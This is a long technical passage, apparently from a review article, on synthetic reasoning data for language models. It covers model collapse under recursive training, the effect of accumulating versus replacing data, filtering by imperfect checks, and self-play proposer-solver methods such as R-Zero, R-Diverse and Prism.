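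Ba and colleagues tested the measure on 90 pairs of solutions to the same problems. They gradually replaced the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the other's until both used the same method. PLDiv's loop score fell by 59.5 percent, while the Vendi score fell by only 4.2 percent. Part of this gap arises because the loop score squares d − b. If the loop in the example filled at 0.5 instead of 0.7, d − b would halve, but the loop's contribution would fall by three quarters, to 0.01. It is fairer to compare how well each score predicted the share of steps replaced. PLDiv accounted for 56 percent of the variation and the Vendi score for 32 percent, so the loops do contain additional information. The researchers did not train a student, so it is still unknown whether data with a higher PLDiv score leads to better results.

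*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It describes training a model on solutions that follow between 1 and 64 strategies, before a stage of reinforcement learning. Using more strategies gave a higher Vendi score, and the best final models tended to be those trained on more varied solutions, but accuracy did not rise with every increase in the score.

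### More sources or more methods

Guha and colleagues found that one or two good sources of questions worked better than sixteen, but their additional sources were weaker on average, so the finding is consistent with these results. The number of sources is also a poor guide to how many methods a student has to learn. Sixteen collections of school word problems may require little more than multiplication and subtraction, while one archive of competition problems may require hundreds of techniques. Mixing sources can therefore lower scores even if a wider range of solution methods, at the same quality, raises them.

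Mixing different types of problems can help when they require different kinds of reasoning. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) compared training sets of 5,000 examples for questions about cause and effect. Some sets contained only one level of causal reasoning, such as predicting what happens if someone intervenes. On tests unlike the training data, the best of these sets gave an accuracy 5.7 percent lower than a mixture of levels did.

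Adding more types of task may not help. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), one student trained with RLVR on a set of functions, and another trained on a mixture that included bijective functions, in which every output comes from exactly one input. On the test least like the training data, the first student scored 6.0 percent and the second 25.2 percent. Two repeats gave similar gaps. The second student also derived its answers in 92 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for the first. To check whether the number of functions explained the difference, the researchers gave the first student as many functions as the second, but without adding bijective ones, and its results did not improve.

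## Repeated training on model output: theory and experiments

In the experiments described so far, a generator writes problems and a student learns from them once, but a student can also become the next teacher. The 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the solutions for PrismMath-7B had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and new pretraining collections include some web text written by earlier models. Under simple assumptions, repeating this process many times leads to model collapse, in which models progressively lose rare content and accuracy.

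### How a rare type of problem disappears

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) explain the effect with two simple cases, a discrete distribution and a normal distribution. Nature published the paper a year after a widely discussed preprint.

Problem types are an example of discrete outcomes. Suppose tide problems make up 1 in 10,000 of the problems a generator produces. The chance that a set of 10,000 problems contains none is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. Now suppose the next generator reproduces the frequencies in that set. If the set has no tide problems, the new generator will never produce one, and neither will any later generator that does the same with its predecessor's output.

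Even if the first set includes a tide problem, the type may disappear from a later set. The table gives the chance that this has happened by a given generation, for two starting frequencies.

| Generation | 1 in 10,000 at the start | 10 in 10,000 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |
| 50 | 96% | 68% |

A type that is ten times as common lasts roughly ten times as long. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) similarly proves that the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to the word's count in the original text.

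Over many repeats of the whole process, the average frequency of tide problems stays at 1 in 10,000. After ten generations, though, about 84 percent of the repeats have no tide problems left. The other 16 percent have about six per set on average, because the type became more common in some of them by chance.

### How a range of values shrinks

Suppose difficulty, which varies continuously, follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. In each generation, a program draws 100 values from the current distribution and fits a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. On average, this is slightly smaller than the squared distance from the true mean, so the expected fitted variance is 99/100 of the previous one. After 100 generations, the expected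 variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent of the original.

Most runs lose more than that, because the variance happens to grow in a few runs, which raises the average. The median run keeps only about 13 percent of its original variance.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, so the average variance across runs stays constant. But the median variance still falls to 36 percent of its original value after 100 generations and to about 0.004 percent after 1,000. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single run, since a developer trains only one series of models.

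Larger samples slow the loss of variance. According to a theorem in *Context Collapse* (2026), the variance in the unbiased version of this calculation shrinks to zero with certainty exactly when the sum 1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + … grows without limit, where kᵢ is one less than the sample size in generation i. The sum grows without limit if the sample size stays constant, and even if it increases as 100, 200, 300 and so on. If the sample size doubles every generation, the sum stays finite and some variance survives.

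### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token block of the articles, the model wrote the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original. Each new model then trained on the previous model's dataset and wrote another, for nine generations. They repeated the experiment five times.

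Perplexity can be read as the effective number of tokens over which a model spreads its prediction, so lower is better. On the original articles, it was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the human text. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, the increase was small. That run also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the human text may not account for all of the difference.

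More of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the original model assigned a high probability, but some of it became so odd that the original model would almost never have produced it. In the published example, the prompt is a passage about English church towers, and by the ninth generation the continuation has turned into a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalizing repeated phrases didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

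The design probably sped up the decline. The model generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so each generation lost rare continuations because of the search method as well as by chance. However, the prompts in every generation were passages of human text, similar to the human-written seed tasks in many pipelines, and these alone did not prevent the decline.

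Including a new random 10 percent of the original problems in each generation can bring back types of problem that have been lost. If one of the 10,000 original problems is about tides, the sample will include it in about one generation out of ten. The sample can't add types that the original data lacks.

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, found that factual accuracy deteriorates under repeated training on model output while the text stays fluent, so the damage can be hard to see from the prose. Worked solutions could similarly stay neatly laid out after their arithmetic has become unreliable.

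### Replacing data and adding to it

In the main Nature experiment, each generation's output replaced the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with accumulation, in which each generation's output is added to all the earlier data, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size for the next model.

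When each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the error on test stories rose with every generation, for every model size and at both sampling temperatures, and it rose faster at the lower temperature. When the synthetic data was added to the earlier data instead, the error stayed the same or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was already synthetic. It still kept the error from rising because it didn't come from the models being trained and it never changed.

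The researchers also proved a result for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. Each round adds T examples, and the answers contain random noise with variance σ². Earlier work had shown that the error after n rounds of replacement is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n.

With accumulation it is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error of the first round. Round i contributes only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the model by 1/i as much, and the squared error by 1/i².

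Having more data explains only part of the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered the case where each model trains on a purely synthetic set that grows as fast as the accumulated one. The terms are then 1/i instead of 1/i², so their sum grows without bound, though slowly. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first round's.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
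|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Because compute is limited, developers can't keep training on an ever-larger dataset. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise in which all the data accumulates but each new model trains on a sample of it. With this approach, test error seems to level off in experiments, although no one had proved that it must. *Collapse or Thrive* compares three ways of using the data, in two statistical models and in language-model fine-tuning, and also concludes that developers can contain collapse.

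A bounded average error does not guarantee that rare content survives, because each rare detail contributes only a small part of that error. In another experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, an image model was trained repeatedly on pictures of faces. With accumulation, it kept the main differences between faces but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses and accessories.

### Where harm remains

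The regression result assumes that errors in the synthetic answers are random noise that averages out to zero. If a teacher model keeps making the same mistake, more data will not cancel it out. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues analyze this situation in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), using a linear model in which the synthetic data differs from the real data by a fixed amount. In this model, some extra error remains unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero.

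Suppose a student estimates a length of 40 metres by averaging many measurements, 20 percent of which are synthetic and center on 50 metres. As the student adds measurements in the same proportion, the average approaches 42 metres instead of 40. With a synthetic share of 1 percent, it approaches 40.1 metres.

*Strong Model Collapse* predicts that larger models generally degrade more than smaller ones when synthetic data differs significantly from real data. This trend can reverse when a model has more than enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a safe upper limit on the proportion of synthetic data, and this limit varies from task to task.

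Some of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including unlimited growth in error, any increase in error, vanishing variance, and the loss of rare data. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. The regression result is open to the same dispute, since its error is bounded but 64 percent above the starting point.

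Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, or on an enormous number of generations. With 10,000 problems per generation, chance alone could take about 20,000 generations to leave only one type. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically as synthetic text accumulates on the web, but they do expect some rare data to be lost, and say that no one knows how much or how fast. The loss of rare data is the more relevant forecast for reasoning data, because a model could lose whole kinds of problem without much effect on its average score.

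### One outside example per round

In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) study exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the normal distribution and simple frequency tables. They show that a model in this class collapses if each new version is a maximum-likelihood fit to samples from the previous version alone. Adding a single outside data point in each round can prevent complete collapse, even when the model's own samples vastly outnumber it.

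A prior, which is a built-in preference for some parameter values over others, can also help prevent collapse. Many common methods for preventing overfitting amount to a prior. Its effect depends on the model. For the Poisson distribution, which describes counts, the prior the researchers tried did not stop the collapse, but outside data did.

A model can avoid collapse and still be inaccurate, however. Suppose the number of steps in a problem follows a Poisson distribution with a true mean of 10, and each round adds one real problem to the generated ones. By the paper's formula, the mean fitted without a prior keeps varying around 10 with a variance of 10/2 = 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2. A developer could get the same accuracy by averaging the step counts of two real problems and ignoring the synthetic ones. Increasing the number of generated problems per round from ten thousand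 to ten million would not improve the estimate.

Adding one outside problem per round helps even less with rare types. If tide problems make up 1 in 10,000 real problems, a generator that has stopped producing them would be given a new one only about once every 10,000 rounds.

Physical Review Letters published a later version of this work in 2026. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* presents it as a step towards preventing a "potentially disastrous scenario". Moore-Colyer reports in *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* that the researchers have not yet tested the principle on larger and more complex models. Jangjoo and colleagues point out that large neural networks have far more parameters than the theory assumes and behave very differently from classical statistical models.

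### Skipping confident predictions

*ForTIFAI* (2025) proposes changing the training step to slow collapse. Models mostly generate tokens to which they give a high probability, so training on their output makes those tokens even more likely. With the paper's method, truncated cross-entropy, the model learns only from tokens it doesn't already predict with high confidence. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) covers the version published in npj Artificial Intelligence.

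The researchers trained two models with about a billion parameters each, from the Llama and Gemma families, over six stages, adding fresh human text to the synthetic text at each stage. They then tested the Llama model on facts from a part of the data that its predecessors had rewritten at every stage. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the researchers counted anything below 75 percent as failure. With ordinary training, the model failed between the first and second generation. With the new method, it lasted about three generations, which the paper reports as a factor of 2.3 (1.7 in its conclusion). This factor measures how much longer the model lasted, although Parker describes it as an increase in the tolerable proportion of synthetic data.

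The evidence for mathematics is much weaker. In a version of the experiment that included GSM8K problems, the Llama model's GSM8K score fell from 8.1 to 5.9 percent with ordinary training and from 9.5 to 6.2 percent with the new method. The final gap of 0.3 points is about four questions on the GSM8K test, and both models lost more than a quarter of their already low starting scores.

### Selection by an imperfect check

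Reasoning pipelines can check answers and discard the wrong ones, a defense against collapse that most of this theory leaves out. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) argues that selecting synthetic data this way can prevent collapse even when the check is imperfect, and analyzes the conditions under which it works.

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly with probability a. A check accepts correct solutions with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is

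at / (at + (1 − a)f).

If a is 0.4, t is 0.8 and f is 0.2, the check rejects a fifth of the correct solutions and accepts a fifth of the wrong ones, but it still raises the share of correct solutions from 40 to 73 percent. If the next model reproduces this mix exactly and the same check filters its output, the share rises to 91 percent, and another such round raises it to 98 percent. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct solution by t/f, so the share rises whenever t is greater than f.

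This calculation assumes that the check treats all wrong answers alike. In practice, it may catch random slips but accept a plausible mistake. In the question about five posts 10 metres apart, suppose 80 percent of solutions give the correct 40 metres and 20 percent give 50. A model acting as judge accepts the correct answer 80 percent of the time but accepts the mistake 90 percent of the time, because it makes the same error. Each round multiplies the odds of the mistake by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so after ten rounds 45 percent of the solutions are wrong, even though the same judge could be improving the data on every other problem.

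Selection therefore works if the check accepts right answers at a higher rate than any common mistake, and if the model sometimes finds the right answer. A program that computes the answer independently meets the first condition far more reliably than a vote or a judge from the same model family. In the inequality from Li, Sun and Deng, such a program is a signal from outside the model, and the information it adds can offset the information the model loses through sampling.

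### Why a check cannot restore missing problem types

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, enough to distinguish an acceptable solution from an unacceptable one. Verdicts cover only problems that the generator has already written, so a verdict on a shopping problem cannot show that tide problems are missing.

The arithmetic is simple. If type k makes up a share pₖ of the generated problems and the check accepts a share rₖ of them, its share of the filtered set is

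pₖrₖ / (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …).

When pₖ is zero, the result is zero, however good the check is. A type with a very small share can recover if the check accepts it more often than other types, but correctness filters usually accept rare types less often, because those types tend to be harder.

The earlier filter that required three correct answers cut the share of hard problems from 40 percent to about 5.5 percent. If a new generator is trained to reproduce that mix and its output goes through the same filter, the share falls to about 0.5 percent, even though every answer in the final set could be correct.

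Training can counteract this decline, because the pipeline accepts more hard problems as the model gets better at them. A pipeline can also deliberately favor rare problems, as Prismatic Synthesis does by keeping only problems that fall into small clusters. Both remedies work only if the generator sometimes writes such problems.

### How well the theory fits reasoning pipelines

The rule that a lost type of problem never returns holds exactly only for a generator that copies frequencies from a table. A neural network gives some probability to texts unlike any in its latest training set. After fine-tuning on 10,000 problems, none of them about tides, a model can still write a tide problem when a prompt asks for one, because its pretraining data covered tides. In practice, a "lost" type has usually become too rare to appear without a specific request. A topic list or a source document can supply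 that request, unless whoever compiled it overlooked the same types.

Learning from a stronger teacher also changes the risk of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that train on one another's output. Whether a model collapses depends on whether any of its information comes, directly or through other models, from an unstable source, meaning one cut off from stable data. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its teacher draws only on stable sources. For example, DeepSeek-R1 does not change when students learn from its solutions, so a thousand students could train on them without starting a cycle of decline. The students could still all inherit its blind spots, because a stable teacher's output can be narrow.

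Most pipelines also run for only one or two generations, so theorems about what happens after many generations matter less in practice than what the first generation leaves out. Chance is a minor cause of these omissions in large datasets. In a million problems, a type with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 would appear about 100 times, with a negligible risk of being missed entirely. Systematic preferences are a bigger concern, because a larger dataset doesn't weaken them. If a generator writes a certain type half as often as its training data contains it, and each later generator does the same, a type that starts at 5 percent falls to about 0.005 percent after ten generations. Tan and colleagues found such a preference in a single generation, when their models almost never asked pupils to find a mistake in someone's reasoning.

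Many pipelines keep using human data, which makes them closer to accumulation than to replacement. But the human data may be a small, fixed set, like the 175 seed tasks in *Self-Instruct*. Such a set can keep the task types it contains in the training data, but any other types have to come from another source.

The theory applies less well to how open datasets now develop, with many developers training models on answers from the same few teachers and then releasing their own data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little research has examined the long-term effects of models deliberately training on one another's data. The theorems assume a closed loop, which better fits systems in which one model writes the problems, answers them and trains on the results.

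## Experiments in which a model writes its own training problems

In self-play training, a language model acts as both a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which answers them. The results train both roles. Developers hope that the problems will get harder as the solver improves, without people writing any. But the proposer may find a few kinds of problem that earn a reward and keep writing them.

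### The proposer and solver loop

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one pretrained model and no problems at all. Each round has three steps:

1. The proposer writes competition-style mathematics problems, always from the same prompt. The solver, which stays fixed, answers each one ten times, and the proposer earns a reward based on how far the answers agree.
2. The proposer, now fixed, writes 8,000 problems. The solver again answers each one ten times, and a majority vote supplies the stored answer. A program keeps the problems on which three to seven answers match the vote.
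3. The solver trains on these problems with RLVR, using the stored answers as the key.

Let s be the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is 2 × min(s, 1 − s), which has a maximum of 1. If five of ten answers agree, s is 0.5 and the reward is 1. If nine agree, s is 0.9 and the reward is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The formula measures agreement, not correctness, so an ambiguous problem, like the earlier one about the days from Monday to Friday, can earn the full reward.

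To discourage repetition, the program groups similar problems in each batch using BLEU, a score for shared runs of words. It then subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every problem in that group. In a batch of 128, each problem in a group of 32 loses 0.25. A problem with s = 0.5 would still get 0.75, but one with s = 0.9 would get zero, the minimum reward.

The penalty catches only some kinds of repetition. The chickens-and-rabbits problem and its renumbered copy have a BLEU score of about 0.69, high enough to group them, while the car park problem scores about 0.03 against the original. The program also compares problems only within the current batch, so a proposer can repeat its first-round problems in the fourth round without penalty.

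The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over seven mathematics tests. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini check samples of the stored answers.

| Round | Solver's score | Stored answers right, by GPT-4o | Stored answers right, by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |

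Most of the gain came in the first round, and the score was falling by the fourth. Training the proposer helped at first. According to the *R-Zero* project page, a solver trained on problems from an untrained proposer reached only 44.4.

### Answers from running code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a code executor, a program that runs other programs. One model is both proposer and solver, and its tasks are about short Python programs. For some tasks, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the executor runs them to get the correct output. For example, the program might sort a list and return every second item, starting with the first. Given the list 5, 2, 9, 1, it returns 1, 5. The solver may have to predict that output, or find a list that would produce it, such as 1, 2, 5. In a third kind of task, the solver writes the program from examples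 of inputs and outputs.

The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. A task the solver gets right half the time gets a reward of 0.5, one it gets right nine times in ten gets 0.1, and one it gets right once in ten gets 0.9. R-Zero can't sensibly give such a high reward for very hard problems, because the most common answer is unreliable when ten answers hardly agree, whereas the executor's answer is as reliable for hard tasks as for easy ones.

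The inequality from Li, Sun and Deng implies that the executor, unlike the vote, brings in information from outside the model. Training only on code tasks also raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

The proposer's prompt includes some earlier tasks and a request for different ones, to discourage repetition. The executor can't enforce that request because it checks whether a program runs, not whether the reasoning is new.

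### Repetition that the penalty misses

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, tracked repetition in R-Zero over five rounds. New problems increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds, and problems within a round increasingly required the same reasoning, even though the repetition penalty fell steadily. GPT-4o compared samples of new problems with the three most similar earlier ones and judged that the share repeating one of them rose from 71 percent at first to 84 percent by the end. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), another proposal for R-Zero's loop, likewise describes the penalty as encouraging only surface variety.

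Li and colleagues propose two remedies. One is a memory that holds an embedding of every usable problem from earlier rounds. A new problem loses half the amount by which its similarity to the closest stored problem exceeds 0.5, plus half the amount by which its average similarity to all stored problems exceeds 0.25. For example, a problem with a closest match of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. Li and colleagues write the basic reward without R-Zero's doubling, so its maximum is 0.5, and this penalty would halve it. The average term matters for a problem that doesn't copy any single stored problem but resembles many of them.

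The other remedy compares problems by the programs that solve them. A code-writing model turns each problem into a short Python function with neutral variable names, and a second model embeds the function. For the chickens-and-rabbits problem, the function might take a heads and b legs and return (b − 2a)/2, which gives 12 for 35 heads and 94 legs. The car park problem needs the same function, with vehicles for heads and wheels for legs, so the two problems get nearly the same embedding. Li and colleagues use a similar pair as an example. The method depends on the code-writing model finding the same solution for both problems, and suits only problems that a program can solve.

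| Qwen3-4B, mathematics average | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse | 50.7 | 52.6 |

The model scored 42.6 before training, so by the fifth round R-Zero had lost nearly all its gains. After three rounds the two methods were only 1.6 points apart, so the remedies did more to prevent the decline than to speed up early progress. R-Diverse's further gain of 1.9 points between rounds 3 and 5 is less certain, because more than half of it came from two AIME competitions with 30 problems each. With Qwen3-8B, R-Zero declined much less, from 54.7 to 53.1, and R-Diverse reached 56.5.

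Removing the memory lowered R-Diverse's final score for the smaller model to 49.6, and removing the comparison by program lowered it to 50.5. Part of the memory's benefit came from also training the solver on old problems, which made up 30 percent of its data. Without them, the score was 51.2. Even with both the memory and the comparison in place, GPT-4o judged 53 percent of the final round's problems to be repeats.

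*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) uses a fixed model to write questions on listed topics instead of training the proposer. It then changes some of the questions and selects whole pools of them by total reward. Its repetition penalty has ten times the weight of R-Zero's, so a question that resembles a tenth of its pool loses 1, which equals the highest possible reward, instead of 0.1. It still compares questions by BLEU, so the car park problem would again count as new.

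### Collapse onto a few topics

In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) measured how much of mathematics a proposer covers. He computed embeddings for about 12,500 problems from MATH, divided them into 128 clusters that roughly correspond to topics, and assigned each generated problem to the nearest cluster.

| Proposer | Clusters with any problems | Share of problems in the ten largest clusters |
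|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism, Mishra's method | 107 | 42.4% |

R-Zero's training therefore made the proposer narrower than the model it started from. One cluster held 951 problems, almost two fifths of the total and nearly 50 times the average cluster size. Nearly all of them were about dividing polynomials. A typical one is to find the smallest n for which xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + x + 1 is divisible by x² + x + 1. The answer is 2, because the two expressions are then identical. Another uses x³ + x² + x + 1 as the divisor, which makes the answer 3.

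A third published example is to find when xⁿ + 1 is divisible by x² + x + 1. It never is, because the remainder cycles through x + 1, −x and 2 as n increases. If the solver's vote produces a number, the stored answer must be wrong.

Prism (unrelated to Prismatic Synthesis) gives the proposer a larger reward for problems in rarely visited clusters. It multiplies a difficulty score by 1 + 5e^(−v), where v is the number of recent visits to the problem's cluster divided by the average for all clusters. The multiplier is 6 for an unvisited cluster, about 2.8 for an average one and about 1.1 for one with four times the average number of visits. The visit counts carry over between rounds. The proposer gets no reward for a problem if fewer than 50 percent or more than 90 percent of the solver's answers agree, however rare the topic.

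The fall from 89 clusters to 65 is good evidence of narrowing, since R-Zero's reward doesn't use these clusters. The rise to 107 is weaker evidence of variety, because Prism's reward favors spreading problems over the same clusters that Mishra counts. The clusters also come only from MATH, so Prism can't reward a topic that MATH lacks.

Prism's test scores are harder to interpret. Mishra reports 81.0 percent on 500 MATH problems, compared with 79.6 for R-Zero. That 1.4-point difference amounts to seven problems, and each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points from chance alone. Across all seven mathematics tests, Prism averaged 52.5 and R-Zero 49.9. Mishra says he reran R-Zero under matching conditions, but all seven of its scores match the published ones to two decimal places. A new run would almost never produce identical scores, so the two methods may not have had the same training.

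### Bringing in text from outside

A proposer can also base its problems on documents. In PasoDoble, the method introduced in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the proposer receives a passage of mathematical text from a pretraining collection and writes a question and its answer. The solver then makes six attempts. If p is the share that match the proposer's answer, the difficulty reward is 1.1 − p.

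The diversity reward is 0.2 times the share of the last 100 questions that are not similar to the new one. Two questions count as similar if their Jaccard similarity is above 0.3. If the solver gets a question right half the time and 10 of the last 100 questions are similar to it, the proposer's total reward is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78. If 80 are similar, the reward is zero, because the program rejects any question when more than 70 of the last 100 are similar to it. The program also rejects questions with p of 0.2 or less, since the proposer's own answer is probably wrong.

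The similarity cut-off is loose. If single words were the units of comparison, the car park and chickens-and-rabbits problems would only just count as similar, but so might many unrelated problems that share common words.

For Qwen3-1.7B, removing the diversity reward from training lowered the average score on six mathematics tests from 38.3 to 34.7. Removing the passages lowered the average from 51.2 to 46.2 for a 4-billion-parameter model but raised it slightly for the two smallest models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small models could not understand the passages well enough to write correct answers about them.

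Without passages, the questions concentrated on algebra, geometry and calculus, and became easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues gave the original model the first 80 percent of each question and had it write the rest. It reproduced the ending exactly for 22 percent of questions at the start of training and 31 percent after 200 steps. With passages, the share was 15 percent at the start and 12 percent at the end. However, the proposer copied 40 to 50 percent of its questions directly from the passages.

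SPICE, another method from 2025, also has the model write questions about retrieved documents. In the results that Mishra collected for Qwen3-4B, SPICE averaged 50.6 on the seven tests and R-Zero averaged 49.9. The lead came entirely from the 2025 AIME competition, where SPICE scored 19.1 and R-Zero scored 9.6, a difference of about three problems. SPICE averaged slightly lower than R-Zero on the other six tests. These scores don't show that using documents helps a solver much, though it may still widen the range of questions.

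*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses a small set of human-written examples to guide the proposer. In Mishra's comparison, the method averaged 49.1 with the larger of two example sets and 48.6 with the smaller. Mishra argues that the examples let the model improve for longer before progress stops, but pull the problems towards the topics people chose.

### Training a generator without running the solver

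All these methods run the solver several times on every candidate problem. That is practical for short mathematics questions, but a single attempt to repair a large piece of software can take tens of minutes. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) therefore use a method called PROPEL, which trains a generator with a prediction of difficulty that takes little compute.

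One method first generates a pool of tasks and runs the solver on them once. A frozen copy of the generator then processes each task, and a small classifier, called a probe, learns to predict from the copy's internal activations whether the task is useful. For code and mathematics, "useful" means that the solver succeeds on one, two or three of eight attempts. The probe's score is the reward when the generator is trained, so the solver doesn't run during that training.

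For code tasks aimed at a 3-billion-parameter solver, the share of useful tasks rose from 10.1 to 20.0 percent. Training with the solver in the loop raised it only to 14.0 percent and took more than twice as many solver attempts. But the tasks became much more alike. The most common topic before training made up 32 percent of the output, while sorting, the most common topic afterward, made up 74 percent.

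Taking the lower of two probes' scores reduced this concentration a little. The last column below estimates how many useful tasks per thousand fall outside the most common topic, assuming useful tasks are spread over topics in the same way as the rest.

| Solver and generator | Useful tasks | Most common topic | Useful tasks on other topics, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, before training | 10.1% | 32% | 69 |
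| 3 billion, one probe | 20.0% | 74% | 53 |
| 3 billion, two probes | 17.3% | 69% | 54 |
| 7 billion, before training | 5.3% | 29% | 37 |
| 7 billion, one probe | 12.6% | 67% | 41 |
| 7 billion, two probes | 9.8% | 54% | 46 |

By this estimate, doubling the useful tasks for the smaller solver reduced the number outside the main topic. But for mathematics problems aimed at the 7-billion-parameter solver, the share of the most common topic fell from 61 to 52 percent while the share of useful problems rose from 17 to 28 percent.

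The method also worked for software repair, where the generator puts bugs into real programs. On 11 code collections the generator had not trained on, the share of useful bugs rose from 9.8 to 19.6 percent. Wolf and colleagues did not report training a solver on any of these tasks, so it is unknown whether a larger supply of useful but similar tasks would improve a model.

### Repeated problems or wrong answers

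Progress in R-Zero could stall because the problems repeat or because the stored answers are wrong. Both got worse in every round, so it's unclear from the decline alone which was responsible. The two can also reinforce each other, because a wrong answer to one problem affects only one training example, but if the proposer writes hundreds of versions of that problem, the solver may learn the same mistake from all of them.

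Huang and colleagues argue that wrong answers are not the main cause. They compared three model sizes and found no common level of stored-answer accuracy at which scores began to fall. They report that the 0.6-billion-parameter model started to decline when 71 percent of its stored answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49 percent were. But the smaller model's first decline was 0.2 points. Drops of more than a point came in rounds with 51 percent accuracy for the smallest model, 52 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 42 percent for the largest. These levels are close enough that wrong answers remain a plausible cause.

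Another of their experiments suggests that inaccurate answers contribute to the decline in score. When one model played both roles, its stored answers were less accurate in every round, at 63, 47 and 33 percent, and its score began to fall after the first round. However, using one model for both roles could also have made the problems more repetitive, which may have contributed to the decline.

R-Diverse gives better evidence that repetition matters. Its solver kept improving through the fifth round, even though its stored answers still come from a vote. Its problems were apparently no easier than R-Zero's. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the solver got 47 to 51 percent of each new set right before training on it, compared with 45 to 53 percent in R-Zero's first three rounds. Li and colleagues don't report how accurate the votes were, so more varied problems could have helped partly by making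 the votes more accurate.

Prism's higher scores can't be credited to variety alone, because it also targets problems on which 75 percent of the solver's answers agree, whereas R-Zero targets 50 percent. A vote with more agreement is usually more reliable.

PasoDoble comes closest to separating the causes, because Zhang and colleagues changed each one in the same system. Removing the diversity reward lowered performance by 3.6 points. Replacing the check on the solver's answers with a coin toss, while still requiring the right format, lowered it by 6.1 points. So both variety and correct rewards contributed. The two drops aren't comparable, because a coin toss removes all information about correctness, while an ordinary set of stored answers is only partly wrong. GPT-5 mini agreed with about 73 percent of the proposer's answers to the questions that the solver trained on.

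PROPEL gets the answers to its code tasks by running programs, so it shows that a generator's range of tasks can narrow even when no answers are wrong. It does not train a solver on these tasks, so it does not measure how much the narrowing would harm one.

A more decisive experiment would run R-Zero's loop with and without a memory of past problems, and in each case compare stored answers from the vote with stored answers from a much stronger model. None of these studies did that. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards the proposer when several versions of the solver disagree, but it still takes the stored answer from a vote over all their attempts.

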